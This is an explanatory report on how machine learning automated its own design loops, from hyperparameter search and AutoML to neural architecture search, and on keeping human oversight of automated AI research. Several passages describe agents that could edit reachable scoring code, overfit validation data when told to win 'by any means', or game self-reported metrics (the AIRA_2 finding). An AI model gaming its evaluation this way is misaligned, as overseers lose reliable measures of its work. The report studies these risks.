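# What Stayed Fixed When Machine Learning Automated Its Own Design Loops

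## Inner loops, outer loops and what "fixed" can mean

Machine learning is a way of making a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. The best-known kind of program made this way is the neural network. It contains adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts them until the network's answers match the examples. Someone still has to choose how large the network is and how its parts connect (the architecture), how big a step each adjustment takes (the learning rate), which quantity the adjustments should reduce (the loss), and which examples to use. Researchers long made these choices by trial and error, training a network, checking how well it did, changing something and training again.

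For over a decade, machine learning researchers have been handing parts of their design work to programs. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, took over choosing many of the settings. Other programs search for architectures, for the rules that update the weights and for the loss itself, and agents built on language models now run whole research projects. Each time, people kept control of something, usually a score, the data behind it and a rule for deciding which changes to keep. Whether this history gives reason to think people can keep their oversight fixed while AI systems do AI research depends largely on what "fixed" means.

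### One search inside another

When a hospital's engineers build a network to flag tumors in scans, they divide their labeled scans into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare trained networks that differ in design. They don't use the test set until they have settled on a design, and then they use it to estimate how well that design will do on new patients.

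The data are split because a network with enough weights can memorize its training scans, so a low error on them is weak evidence of its error on other people's scans. The validation scans have a milder form of this problem, because the winning design won partly by being good and partly by happening to suit them. *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) defines the goal as the lowest expected error on test samples from an unknown distribution. Only a training set and a validation set are accessible beforehand, so validation error is a stand-in for that expected error from the start.

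Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, wrote the tuning of hyperparameters (settings that ordinary training does not adjust) as two nested minimizations. In slightly simplified notation:

$$
\lambda^{*} \in \arg\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^{*}(\lambda)\big)
\quad \text{where} \quad
\theta^{*}(\lambda) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{train}}(\theta, \lambda)
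$$

The right-hand part of the formula is the inner loop, which trains a given design λ by searching for the weights θ with the lowest loss on the training data. The left-hand part is the outer loop, which tries designs from the search space Λ and keeps the one whose trained weights have the lowest loss on the validation data. This validation loss is the outer objective. The formula doesn't use the test data.

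The design λ enters the training loss directly, but it affects the validation loss only through the trained weights. Ridge regression, one of the examples Franceschi and colleagues use, shows the difference. It is ordinary line fitting with a penalty on large weights, so its training loss is the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. When the outer loop changes λ, it changes the loss that the inner loop minimizes, but it can lower the validation loss only by finding a penalty that yields a better model. If the outer loop used training error as its score, the best penalty would always be zero, because any penalty pulls the weights away from the closest fit to the training data. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the general point that separate data prevent the outer level from merely choosing settings that overfit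 the training loss.

Real training seldom reaches the exact minimum in the formula. Franceschi and colleagues therefore replace the inner minimization with a set number of training steps, T, and score the weights after the last one. With gradient descent, the standard method, each step is

$$
\theta_{t} = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta_{t-1})
$$

where η is the learning rate and the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. This does more than save time. If training always arrived at a single best set of weights, the learning rate would not matter, since every workable rate would end in the same place. With a limited number of steps it matters a great deal, and it becomes one more setting for the outer loop to tune. The substitution has a price, though. Where the training loss has several equally low points, the steps may lead to one with a worse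 validation error than its neighbor. The proof that the step-limited problem approaches the exact one assumes, among other things, a single lowest point.

### Three learning rates

Suppose the hospital's outer loop tries learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and scores each trained network on 1,000 validation scans. The error rates are 12%, 8% and 9%. The program keeps 0.01 without a person having to compare the results.

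However, an error can be a missed tumor or a false alarm, and the error rate counts both equally. Suppose that a miss does ten times the harm of a false alarm and that the errors divide as follows.

| Learning rate | Missed tumors | False alarms | Total errors | Cost, with a miss at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 660 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 530 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 70 | 90 | 270 |

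Now 0.001 wins, with about half the weighted error of the previous winner. A factor much smaller than ten would give the same result, because the networks trained at 0.01 and 0.001 tie when a miss counts as much as one and a third false alarms, and 0.001 is better at any higher ratio. The ratio can't be found in the scans or by searching over more learning rates. The person who chose the metric set it, and so determined which learning rate the program's search would select.

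### The parts of a design loop

The metric is one of several things that someone can hand over or hold back.

| Part | What it settles | In the tumor search |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the trained network behaves | Training sets them |
| Settings | What differs between one trial and the next | The learning rate |
| Search space | Which designs the outer loop may try | 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 |
| Objective | What counts as a good score | Error rate, or weighted cost |
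| Data split | Which examples train, compare and test | 1,000 scans for validation |
| Budget | How much computing each trial and the whole search may use | Three training runs |
| Acceptance rule | How scores turn into a decision | Keep the lowest |
| Authority | Who may change any of the above | The hospital's staff |

The evaluation criterion consists of the metric, data, budget and acceptance rule that together determine whether a change counts as better. The evaluator is the program, trained model or person that applies the criterion and returns a score or verdict.

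*Taking the Human out of Learning Applications*, a survey of AutoML by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2018), leaves problem definition, data collection and deployment with people. It divides the automated part into an optimizer, which proposes configurations, and an evaluator, which measures them. The evaluator usually has to train a model to measure a configuration, but it can also estimate the result from outside knowledge, which is fast and may be inaccurate. Even a simple loop can therefore involve a judgment about how carefully to measure.

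Eight years later, *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) described AI agents that modify themselves using nine design choices. These include what changes, who proposes the change, where the feedback comes from, what form it takes and which changes the loop retains. Separating feedback from retention is useful because the same scores can lead to different decisions under different acceptance rules. If the hospital already ran the network trained at 0.001, a rule that required a gain of two percentage points would reject the challenger at 8%, and the hospital would keep its current network. None of the nine choices covers who may rewrite the acceptance rule, which matters in a loop that can edit its own code.

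### Four senses of "fixed"

An evaluation criterion is constant if it does not change during the run, protected if the system under optimization cannot alter it, human-set if people chose it and can replace it, and valid if it still measures what people want. People tend to use "fixed" to mean all four at once. In the tumor search, the error rate was constant, protected and human-set, but it was not valid because it was a poor measure of what the hospital cared about.

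Validation scores can also become less valid during a run in which nothing else changes. Dong lists overfitting through repeated use of the validation data among the limitations of automated tuning. As a rough example, suppose the hospital tries 100 settings, and all 100 networks have a true error rate of 9% on new patients. On 1,000 scans, chance alone moves a measured error rate by about 0.9 percentage points in either direction. If those chance deviations were independent, the best of the 100 networks would probably score near 6.7%, more than two points below its true error rate, even though the metric and the scans stayed the same. Networks trained on the same data tend to fail on the same scans, which makes the effect smaller in practice but does not eliminate it.

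A criterion can be protected from the search program and still change. For example, the hospital's staff might notice the missed tumors halfway through the search and replace the error rate with the weighted cost. The search program has no access to the scoring code before or after the change. The new criterion is better, so keeping a criterion constant is not always desirable.

People can also choose a criterion and fail to protect it. For example, engineers might save a scoring script in a folder that an AI agent can write to while it improves the training code. The script may stay the same throughout the run. A log with no edits would show that it stayed constant, but not that the agent was unable to change it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that self-modifying systems differ in how much of the agent can be rewritten during the improvement cycle. To catch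 drifting objectives and lost abilities, it recommends evaluating on held-out data (data the optimized system can't access), rerunning old tests, and keeping separate versions so that earlier ones can be restored.

Finally, a valid criterion need not come from people. Dong describes scientific discovery systems, such as SAGA, in which an inner loop searches for candidates that score well under the current goal and an outer loop revises the goal based on the outcomes. In Dong's formula for these systems, the inner search takes the goal as given, although a program may have written it. Such a program could conceivably arrive at a score that captures the scientists' purpose better than the one they started with. Dong is wary of this arrangement because scientific objectives are incomplete proxies and autonomous revision makes a system harder to audit. The formula also includes an external scientific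 evaluation by simulation, by experiment or against a broader goal. When a program sets the inner loop's goal, the question of who sets the criterion moves to this external evaluation.

Surveys cover some of these senses better than others. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies 1,250 papers and observes that in any self-improving system some evaluator defines "better". It mainly distinguishes systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluator from systems that also modify the criteria of improvement. Nearly all the papers fall in the first group. "Fixed, external" roughly matches what constant and protected mean here. The survey also sorts systems by who or what validates a change: a person who reviews each one, an automatic signal whose results people audit, or the system alone. It acknowledges that neither classification shows whether the criterion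 is still the right one, so a system in the safest-looking category can still be optimizing the wrong thing.

### Automated AI research and oversight

In automated AI research, AI systems propose, run and interpret experiments that improve AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Automation ranges from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage. As of November 2026, according to the *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute, agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. On that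 description, AI systems do much of the work in the upper rows of the table of parts, while people set the objective, decide what is finally accepted and hold the authority.

Oversight is people's ability to judge what automated research produces, to decide which results to keep, and to stop or redirect the work. Chan and colleagues' definition requires an actor to understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. They also distinguish the capacity for oversight from actual oversight, since a company with competent reviewers may skip the review to save money. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, use the word more narrowly, for auditing models before release, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents. Those activities examine the AI system that does the research, and a system could pass every audit and still produce more experiments than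 anyone can assess.

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. The gap can widen even if nobody relaxes a rule. Ten reviewers who can each check five experiments a week can cover everything when agents produce fifty a week, but only a tenth of the output when they produce five hundred. The gap can also narrow, because AI systems leave extensive logs, can be monitored continuously in ways people would not tolerate, and can help with the checking. Keeping oversight fixed still differs from keeping a validation score fixed. A scoring script works the same way on the thousandth trial as on the first, but a fixed amount of human attention covers a smaller share of the research as its volume grows.

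The older record is still worth consulting, partly because *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts architecture search and automated tuning as weak forms of recursive improvement that are already at work. The paper also raises the possibility that self-improvement will stall because feedback and evaluation of the required quality cannot grow fast enough. A worse outcome is also possible. Research could continue at full speed under evaluation that no longer measures what people want, and the scores alone would not reveal the problem.

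## The validation score: hyperparameter search and AutoML

Hyperparameter search uses the validation score as a proxy for performance on new data. AutoML programs gradually automated more of the choices around that score, but people still chose the score itself.

### Choosing the algorithm along with its settings

WEKA is an open-source package of machine learning algorithms. Its users have to pick an algorithm and then set that algorithm's hyperparameters. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, observed that many users go by reputation or leave the settings at their defaults. They treated the two choices as one problem, combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization, or CASH:

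$$
A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \arg\min_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} L\big(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big)
$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of algorithms, Λ⁽ʲ⁾ is the set of allowed settings for algorithm j, and L is the loss, which in Auto-WEKA is the share of examples the model misclassifies. The average over i is k-fold cross-validation. The program splits the labeled data into k parts, trains on all but one, measures the error on the part it left out, and repeats this until it has left out each part once. This uses the data more fully than a single split, but it takes k training runs to score one setting.

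Thornton and colleagues made the problem searchable by treating the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter. When its value is "random forest", the settings for random forests become active and the settings for all other algorithms are ignored. Auto-WEKA could choose from 39 classifiers, plus methods for selecting input features. Some classifiers combined several others, each with its own settings, and the total came to 786 hyperparameters, too many for any program to try every combination.

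### One round of Bayesian optimization

Auto-WEKA searched the space with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next. Suppose the hospital's tumor search has trained 20 networks and the lowest validation error is 8%. The next round goes as follows.

1. The program fits a statistical model to the 20 results. For any untried setting, this model gives a predicted error and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.
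2. The program computes the expected improvement of many untried settings and picks the setting with the highest value.
3. It trains a network with that setting and measures the validation error.
4. It adds the result to the record and begins the next round with 21 results.

When the time budget runs out, the program returns the setting with the lowest measured error. Expected improvement is

$$
\mathrm{EI}(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{c_{\min} - c(\lambda),\, 0\}\big]
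$$

where c_min is the lowest error so far and c(λ) is the still unknown error of the candidate. A candidate that turns out worse counts as zero, since the program can keep the network it already has. Suppose the statistical model predicts 8.5% for one candidate, give or take 0.5 points, and 9% for another, give or take 2 points. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected improvements are about 0.04 and 0.40 points. The program tries the candidate with the worse prediction, because that one has a fair chance of being much better than 8%.

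Thornton and colleagues used two versions of this method. SMAC predicts with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It picks every second setting at random, in case the forest's predictions are misleading, and drops a new setting as soon as it scores worse than the current best on the folds evaluated so far. TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, estimates where good and poor settings tend to lie and tries candidates that look more like the good ones.

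### Auto-sklearn and what the user still supplied

Feurer, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Auto-sklearn*, applied the approach to scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, with 15 classifiers and 110 hyperparameters. Bayesian optimization starts slowly in a space that large, so they first ran a 24-hour search on each of 140 earlier datasets and stored a strong setting for each. For a new dataset, auto-sklearn computes 38 summary features, such as the numbers of examples and classes, finds the 25 most similar earlier datasets, and tries their stored settings first.

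Auto-sklearn also uses the models that an ordinary search throws away. It builds an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions it averages, by repeatedly adding whichever model most lowers the ensemble's error on the validation data. Feurer and colleagues tried two other ways of weighting the models, but both overfitted the validation set. The finished system won six of the ten phases of the first ChaLearn AutoML challenge.

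The user of an AutoML system supplied a prediction task, labeled examples, a metric, and a budget of time and memory. The system's developers had already chosen the methods it could search over and written the code that split the labeled data for training and validation. The way the validation score was calculated stayed fixed during a run, and it was protected in practice because the search could only choose among the options it was given and could not edit the scoring code. The score could still be a poor measure of model quality, because the user might have chosen a metric that left out something important, and even with a well-chosen metric the search could overfit the validation data.

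### What one metric leaves out

In *Position*, Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) called for a more human-centered AutoML. The criticism came from inside the field, since the group included Hutter, who had worked on both Auto-WEKA and auto-sklearn, and Feurer, the lead author of auto-sklearn. They argued that AutoML research has concentrated on predictive performance and speed, while people in many applications also care about interpretability, causality, fairness and robustness, which are hard to write into a single metric beforehand. A scientist who wants to learn which factors drive a disease, for instance, may get little from an accurate model that nobody can interpret.

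Lindauer and colleagues also object to what they describe as a system where the user presses a button once and gets one design. Practitioners often don't know all their constraints at the start and discover the rest by discussing intermediate results with subject experts. User studies support part of this objection. In one that they cite, participants built models by hand for higher-stakes projects because the automated tools were hard to interpret.

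An AutoML search can optimize several metrics at once, which works for goals that someone can name and measure before the run. Lindauer and colleagues recommend this for some of the missing goals, and they credit AutoML with success at optimizing prediction. Adding metrics doesn't help with a constraint that the hospital discovers halfway through, because a person then has to change the criterion. Lindauer and colleagues acknowledge that involving people can take up their time, but they expect the combination of human expertise and efficient search to make up for it.

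A standard Bayesian optimizer cannot accommodate such a change. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, describe it as a fixed policy. Before the first trial, its designers choose the statistical model, the rule for picking candidates, the search bounds and which outcomes are objectives or constraints, or at least set the rules by which these may change. Their system, Sara, places a language-model agent between the user and the optimizer. The agent can narrow the bounds or reframe the problem during the run when new instructions arrive or the results suggest it. This answers part of the human-centered critique. It also lets the agent change the objective based on its own interpretation of the evidence, which auto-sklearn's search could not do.

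### How search wears out a score

As the hospital's search over 100 equally good settings showed, luck alone can flatter the winner. How much it does so depends on the number of settings and the number of validation examples. With a true error rate of 10% and 900 examples, the standard error of each score, the typical size of its chance deviation, is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{900}} = 0.01
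$$

or one percentage point. If the deviations are independent, the lowest of 100 scores falls on average about 2.5 standard errors below the truth, so the best setting appears to reach about 7.5%. Trying 1,000 settings would bring the apparent best down to about 6.8%. Using 3,600 examples would halve the standard error and leave the best of 100 at about 8.7%.

Because all the settings here are equally good, picking the winner does no harm, and only the reported error is wrong. But if we add one setting that is truly better, with an error rate of 9%, it has to beat the luckiest of the other 100, and it is selected only about 7% of the time.

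Continuing a step-by-step search over a model's settings can make the model worse even as its validation score improves. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on each one to lower its four-fold cross-validation error. Because they knew the process that generated the data, they could also compute the true error. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling throughout the search, while the true error fell for 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. The classifier was adequate for the task, since with 4,096 examples and ideal settings its error rate came within about 0.1 points of the theoretical minimum. The later steps were fitting the settings to random features of the small samples. Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance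 is at least as important in a selection score as being right on average.

Small artificial datasets make this effect more likely, so they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary tuning. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalyzed seven large collections of tuning runs with both validation and test results. They define overtuning as the current winner's test error minus the lowest test error of any winner so far. To compare runs, they divide this difference by the run's largest improvement in test error. If tuning cut test error from 12% to 9% and then settled on a setting with 10%, it lost a third of its gain. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the starting point.

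About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. In about 10%, the search ended with a setting worse than the default or the first one it had tried. These shares exclude the nearly two-fifths of all runs in which tuning barely improved test performance. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while two showed it in more than half of their runs.

Schneider and colleagues then examined 14,400 random-search runs of 500 settings each. Longer searches raised the odds of overtuning, but the effect leveled off. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds by almost half. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times cut them by nearly two-fifths compared with a single split. Bayesian optimization overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by smaller amounts. This evidence suggests that a fixed validation score usually remains reliable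 during the search, and is least reliable when data are scarce and each setting gets only one noisy measurement.

### A second held-out set

The usual remedy is to score the winner on data that wasn't used to choose it. In the case of the 100 equal settings, the winner would score near 10% on 900 fresh examples, give or take a point. Cawley and Talbot recommend nested cross-validation, which repeats the entire search inside each training portion and scores the result on the part left out. The outer score then evaluates the tuning procedure as well as the model.

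Testing the chosen model on fresh data corrects its reported score but does not improve the choice of model. Someone could use the fresh data to choose among the finalists, but the search could not then use those examples, and Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study of 118 datasets in which a separate selection set made the final models worse. The fresh data also stops being an independent test if people look at the result, return to tuning and test again.

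How much tuning on the test set distorts results depends on the case. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure this distortion. For each of eight architectures on five benchmarks, they drew 30 random hyperparameter settings, picked the best by validation score and the best by test score, and repeated this 30 times with new data splits. Choosing by test score inflated the results on every benchmark. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the two methods tied in 48% of the runs, nearly always because they had picked the same setting. In most cases the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of architectures barely changed. This is reassuring for comparisons in which everyone tunes on the same data, but less so for comparisons in which only one side has tuned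 on the test set, or for a hospital that needs an accurate error rate.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, explain why the harm is often small. Suppose the validation data can influence the final model only by selecting one of M descriptions that were settled beforehand. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the validation error of every resulting model lies within

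$$
\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}
$$

of its true error, where n is the number of validation examples. For 100 settings, 900 examples and 95% confidence this allows a gap of 6.8 points, far looser than the typical 2.5. However, the bound grows very slowly with M, so a strategy that fits into a short description cannot have absorbed much about the particular examples.

To test this, Bertran and colleagues had research agents built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, develop models on eight datasets. The agents could see validation scores but not the validation data. The researchers compressed each winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (word fragments) and gave it to a fresh agent that had only the training data. Even with 32 tokens, the fresh agents largely matched the original performance. When the original agents instead had the validation data and were told to maximize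 validation performance by any means, their validation results were more than 10% better than their results on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. This gap disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short prompt. Withholding the validation data from agents therefore helps keep the score valid.

Poor selection can still considerably worsen the results of agents that see only scores. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions for agents, in which choosing each final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. No competitor could select entries this way in practice, but the gain shows how much was lost by relying on the validation score. The paper attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported metrics and to using one validation set for both the search and the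 final choice.

### Language-model agents against classical tuning

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, gave nine tuning methods 24 hours each to improve a small language model, and repeated every run three times. The score was validation loss in bits per byte, where lower is better, and the starting configuration scored about 0.991. TPE, restricted to 14 hyperparameters, reached 0.9768 on average. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, which could rewrite the training code freely, reached 0.9770. That difference is about a tenth of the spread between repeated runs, too small to favor either method. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid that ran a classical optimizer and, on 30% of trials, let the same language model see the optimizer's internal estimates and override its proposal. All these results are the best validation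 scores from some 300 trials, so selection probably makes each look slightly better than it is.

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger advantage for agents. The benchmark has 30 tasks taken from research code, and each method gets five attempts to improve on a baseline. The data, split, metric and evaluation code stay locked. On a scale where 0 matches the baseline and 1 matches the published result, the best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.407, and the best classical method averaged 0.018. The design favors the agents in two ways. They can read the training logs, while the classical methods use only settings and scores. The benchmark also scores the fifth attempt instead of the best of the five, and random search's fifth draw is no more likely to be its best than any other. Under the usual rule of keeping the best result, the gap might be quite different.

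Agents can also design the search space and leave the search to a classical method. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026) first let an agent edit a model for tabular data from start to finish. On four datasets it ended 0.1% behind classical tuning and cost $20 to $50 per dataset. They then had an agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, write alternative code for parts of the model such as preprocessing, architecture and training, without seeing any of the evaluation datasets. TPE searched the enlarged space for each dataset and chose by validation score, and the reported results came from a separate test set. On the same four datasets, this beat classical tuning over the original search space by 1.3%, for about $10 per model.

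Across 45 datasets and five families of models, the average gain was 0.6%. The exception was RealMLP, whose developers had already tuned its defaults across many datasets. The new set of options left RealMLP's results on numerical prediction about the same and made classification 0.8% worse on medium and large datasets. People still decided which parts of each model the agent could vary.

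## The search space and the training recipe: neural architecture search

Most of the tuning programs described so far worked on models whose structure people had already designed. Neural architecture search, or NAS, automates the design of the structure too. People still choose the search space and how the program trains each candidate (the training recipe). Early papers attributed the resulting networks' accuracy to the search, and researchers took a few years to measure how much of that accuracy came from these two human choices.

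### A network that designs networks

According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the field's modern revival began with an experiment that ran on 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks. In that experiment, described in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller specifies a network one choice at a time. The networks it designs recognize images with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. For each layer, the controller chooses the filter height and width (each 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and which earlier layers feed into this one. It draws each choice at random, using probabilities it computes from its earlier choices.

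The program then builds the network and trains it on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. The controller's reward is the highest accuracy on 5,000 validation images during the last five epochs, cubed. Cubing widens the differences, so that accuracies of 90% and 92% become rewards of 0.729 and 0.779. After a batch of m architectures, the program adjusts the controller's weights θ in the direction

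$$
\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{\theta} \log P(a_t \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}; \theta)\,(R_k - b)
$$

where a_t is the choice at step t, R_k is the reward of architecture k, and b is a running average of earlier results. If an architecture does better than the average, the adjustment makes the choices behind it more likely. If it does worse, they become less likely.

Zoph and Le trained 12,800 architectures during the search. They took the one with the best validation accuracy, tuned its learning rate and a few other training settings with a small grid search, and then measured its test error. Their best network had an error of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a similar network designed by people, but they had designed part of their network by hand. They placed pooling layers, which shrink the image, at layers 13 and 24, and with those in place the controller's design reached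 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer, which raised the number of weights from 7.1 million to 37.4 million and lowered the error to 3.65%, a drop about nine times as large as the margin over the human design.

Zoph and Le compared the controller with a random search over the same space on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing language models. The controller's best designs were better than those from the random search, which showed that it had learned something.

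### Weight sharing and DARTS

Most of this method's compute went into training thousands of networks whose weights were then discarded. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced ENAS, in which all candidates share one pool of weights. Each candidate uses and updates the part of the pool that belongs to its layers, so later candidates start with partly trained weights. A search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, over 1,000 times fewer GPU-hours than before, but the evaluator became less accurate. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing prevents any single architecture from reaching its best performance, so the score only estimates how well an architecture would do with its own weights.

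Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did away with the controller. Their program designs a cell, a small block that repeats throughout the full network. For image recognition, each connection in the cell can hold one of eight operations, such as a convolution, pooling or no connection at all. During the search, DARTS runs all eight and mixes their outputs:

$$
\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\; o(x)
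$$

The numbers α determine each operation's share of the mix. With three operations and α values of 1, 0 and −1, the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A small change in α makes a small change in the output, so the program can improve the architecture by gradient descent. It alternates between adjusting α to lower the validation loss and adjusting the network's weights to lower the training loss. This is the nested problem from the start of the report, with the architecture as the design and the inner loop shortened to a single training step. At the end, the program keeps the operations with the largest shares, and the researchers train a larger network of these cells from scratch.

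Liu and colleagues never used the test set for search or selection. Their search took a few GPU-days and found a network with a test error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10. An earlier evolutionary search took 3,150 GPU-days to reach 2.55%. People had still chosen the eight operations, the number of nodes in a cell, how the cells stack and where the network shrinks the image.

### What the search added

One way to measure what a search contributes is to replace it with random choice and keep everything else the same. The ENAS paper had compared its method with one random architecture, and Liu and colleagues had used 24 on CIFAR-10. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) made a fairer comparison by testing two versions of random search in the DARTS search space, with roughly the same amount of computing as DARTS. One version trains many random architectures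 briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times longer and repeats. The other trains a shared pool of weights on random architectures and uses those weights to rank thousands of new random ones.

On CIFAR-10, DARTS had an average test error of 2.78% in Li and Talwalkar's own run, compared with 2.85% for random search with shared weights and 3.03% for random search with early stopping. On Penn Treebank, where lower perplexity means better next-word prediction, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5 and DARTS reached 55.9. A language model designed by people had already reached 54.4.

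These differences are too small to rank the methods. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the random search on Penn Treebank with new random seeds, it reached a perplexity of 56.5 instead of 55.5, and six runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92% test error. They also describe scoring the randomly drawn CIFAR-10 architectures on the test set, which would make random search look slightly better than it is. Still, most of the search methods' supposed advantage over random choice had come from weak baselines. Published scores were also hard to check. Of 12 papers that introduced new NAS methods at leading conferences from 2018 onward, none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

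Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same search space, and trained all 16 with the method's own recipe. They then computed the relative improvement,

$$
RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{search}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}
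$$

using average test accuracies. This is a low bar, because the baseline is the average random architecture and not the best of several.

| Dataset | Methods that beat random, out of 8 | Best relative improvement (%) | Worst relative improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 0.74 (CNAS) | −0.48 (NSGANET) |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 2.87 (StacNAS) | −3.44 (ENAS) |
| Sport8 | 5 | 0.67 (ENAS) | −2.05 (NAO) |
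| MIT67 | 6 | 2.00 (NSGANET) | −1.53 (NAO) |
| Flowers102 | 5 | 1.47 (NSGANET) | −2.48 (CNAS) |

In 13 of the 40 cases, the search did worse than the average random architecture, and the median improvement was about 0.24%. Only PDARTS, a variant of DARTS, beat the random average on all five datasets. Most methods did better than random on CIFAR-10, the dataset their developers had tuned them on.

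The training recipe affected accuracy far more than the architecture search did. Yang and colleagues took eight random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 with ten recipes. The fullest recipe included longer training, wider layers and several ways of altering the images, such as blanking out a square patch. It raised accuracy by over three percentage points over the simplest one, whereas the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the best recipe, one of the random architectures reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result.

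Architectures in the DARTS search space perform so similarly that searching it gains little. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from the space, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. When they trained 32 architectures twice with different random seeds, about a quarter of all pairs swapped rank. Even a deliberately poor set of operations lowered the scores by only 0.18 points. The experts who designed the space had already excluded most bad networks, largely by how they connected the cells.

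Yang and colleagues tested only methods that needed less than four GPU-days, in search spaces that experts had built to be full of good designs. A search can contribute more where good designs are rare, so this evidence doesn't show that architecture search is useless.

### Shared benchmarks and reporting rules

Some researchers trained every architecture in a small search space and published the scores, so that a search method can look up a candidate's accuracy instead of training it. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) describes NAS-Bench-101 as covering 423,624 architectures on CIFAR-10, with three training runs at each of four training lengths. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) covers three datasets and 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, each with six connections that hold one of five operations. The paper also uses the benchmark to compare ten search algorithms.

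Such a table keeps the search space and the training recipe the same for everyone, so any difference in results must come from the search method or from chance. But no method can find a design that isn't in the table.

Li and Talwalkar also asked for strong random-search baselines, experiments that remove one component at a time, and results from several independent runs. Yang and colleagues wanted papers to report accuracy with and without training tricks, the accuracy of random architectures, results on several datasets, and the computation used to tune the search method. Accuracy figures reported this way are better evidence about the search.

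### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of the expert design from the search space. Its candidates are short programs built from 65 mathematical operations at roughly high-school level, with no ready-made layers or gradients. In each program, Setup prepares the memory, Predict produces an answer for an example, and Learn runs after the program receives the correct answer. Fixed code runs all three parts on training examples, then runs only Predict on validation examples and computes the score. Predict is never given the current example's label, so a program can't score well by copying the answer.

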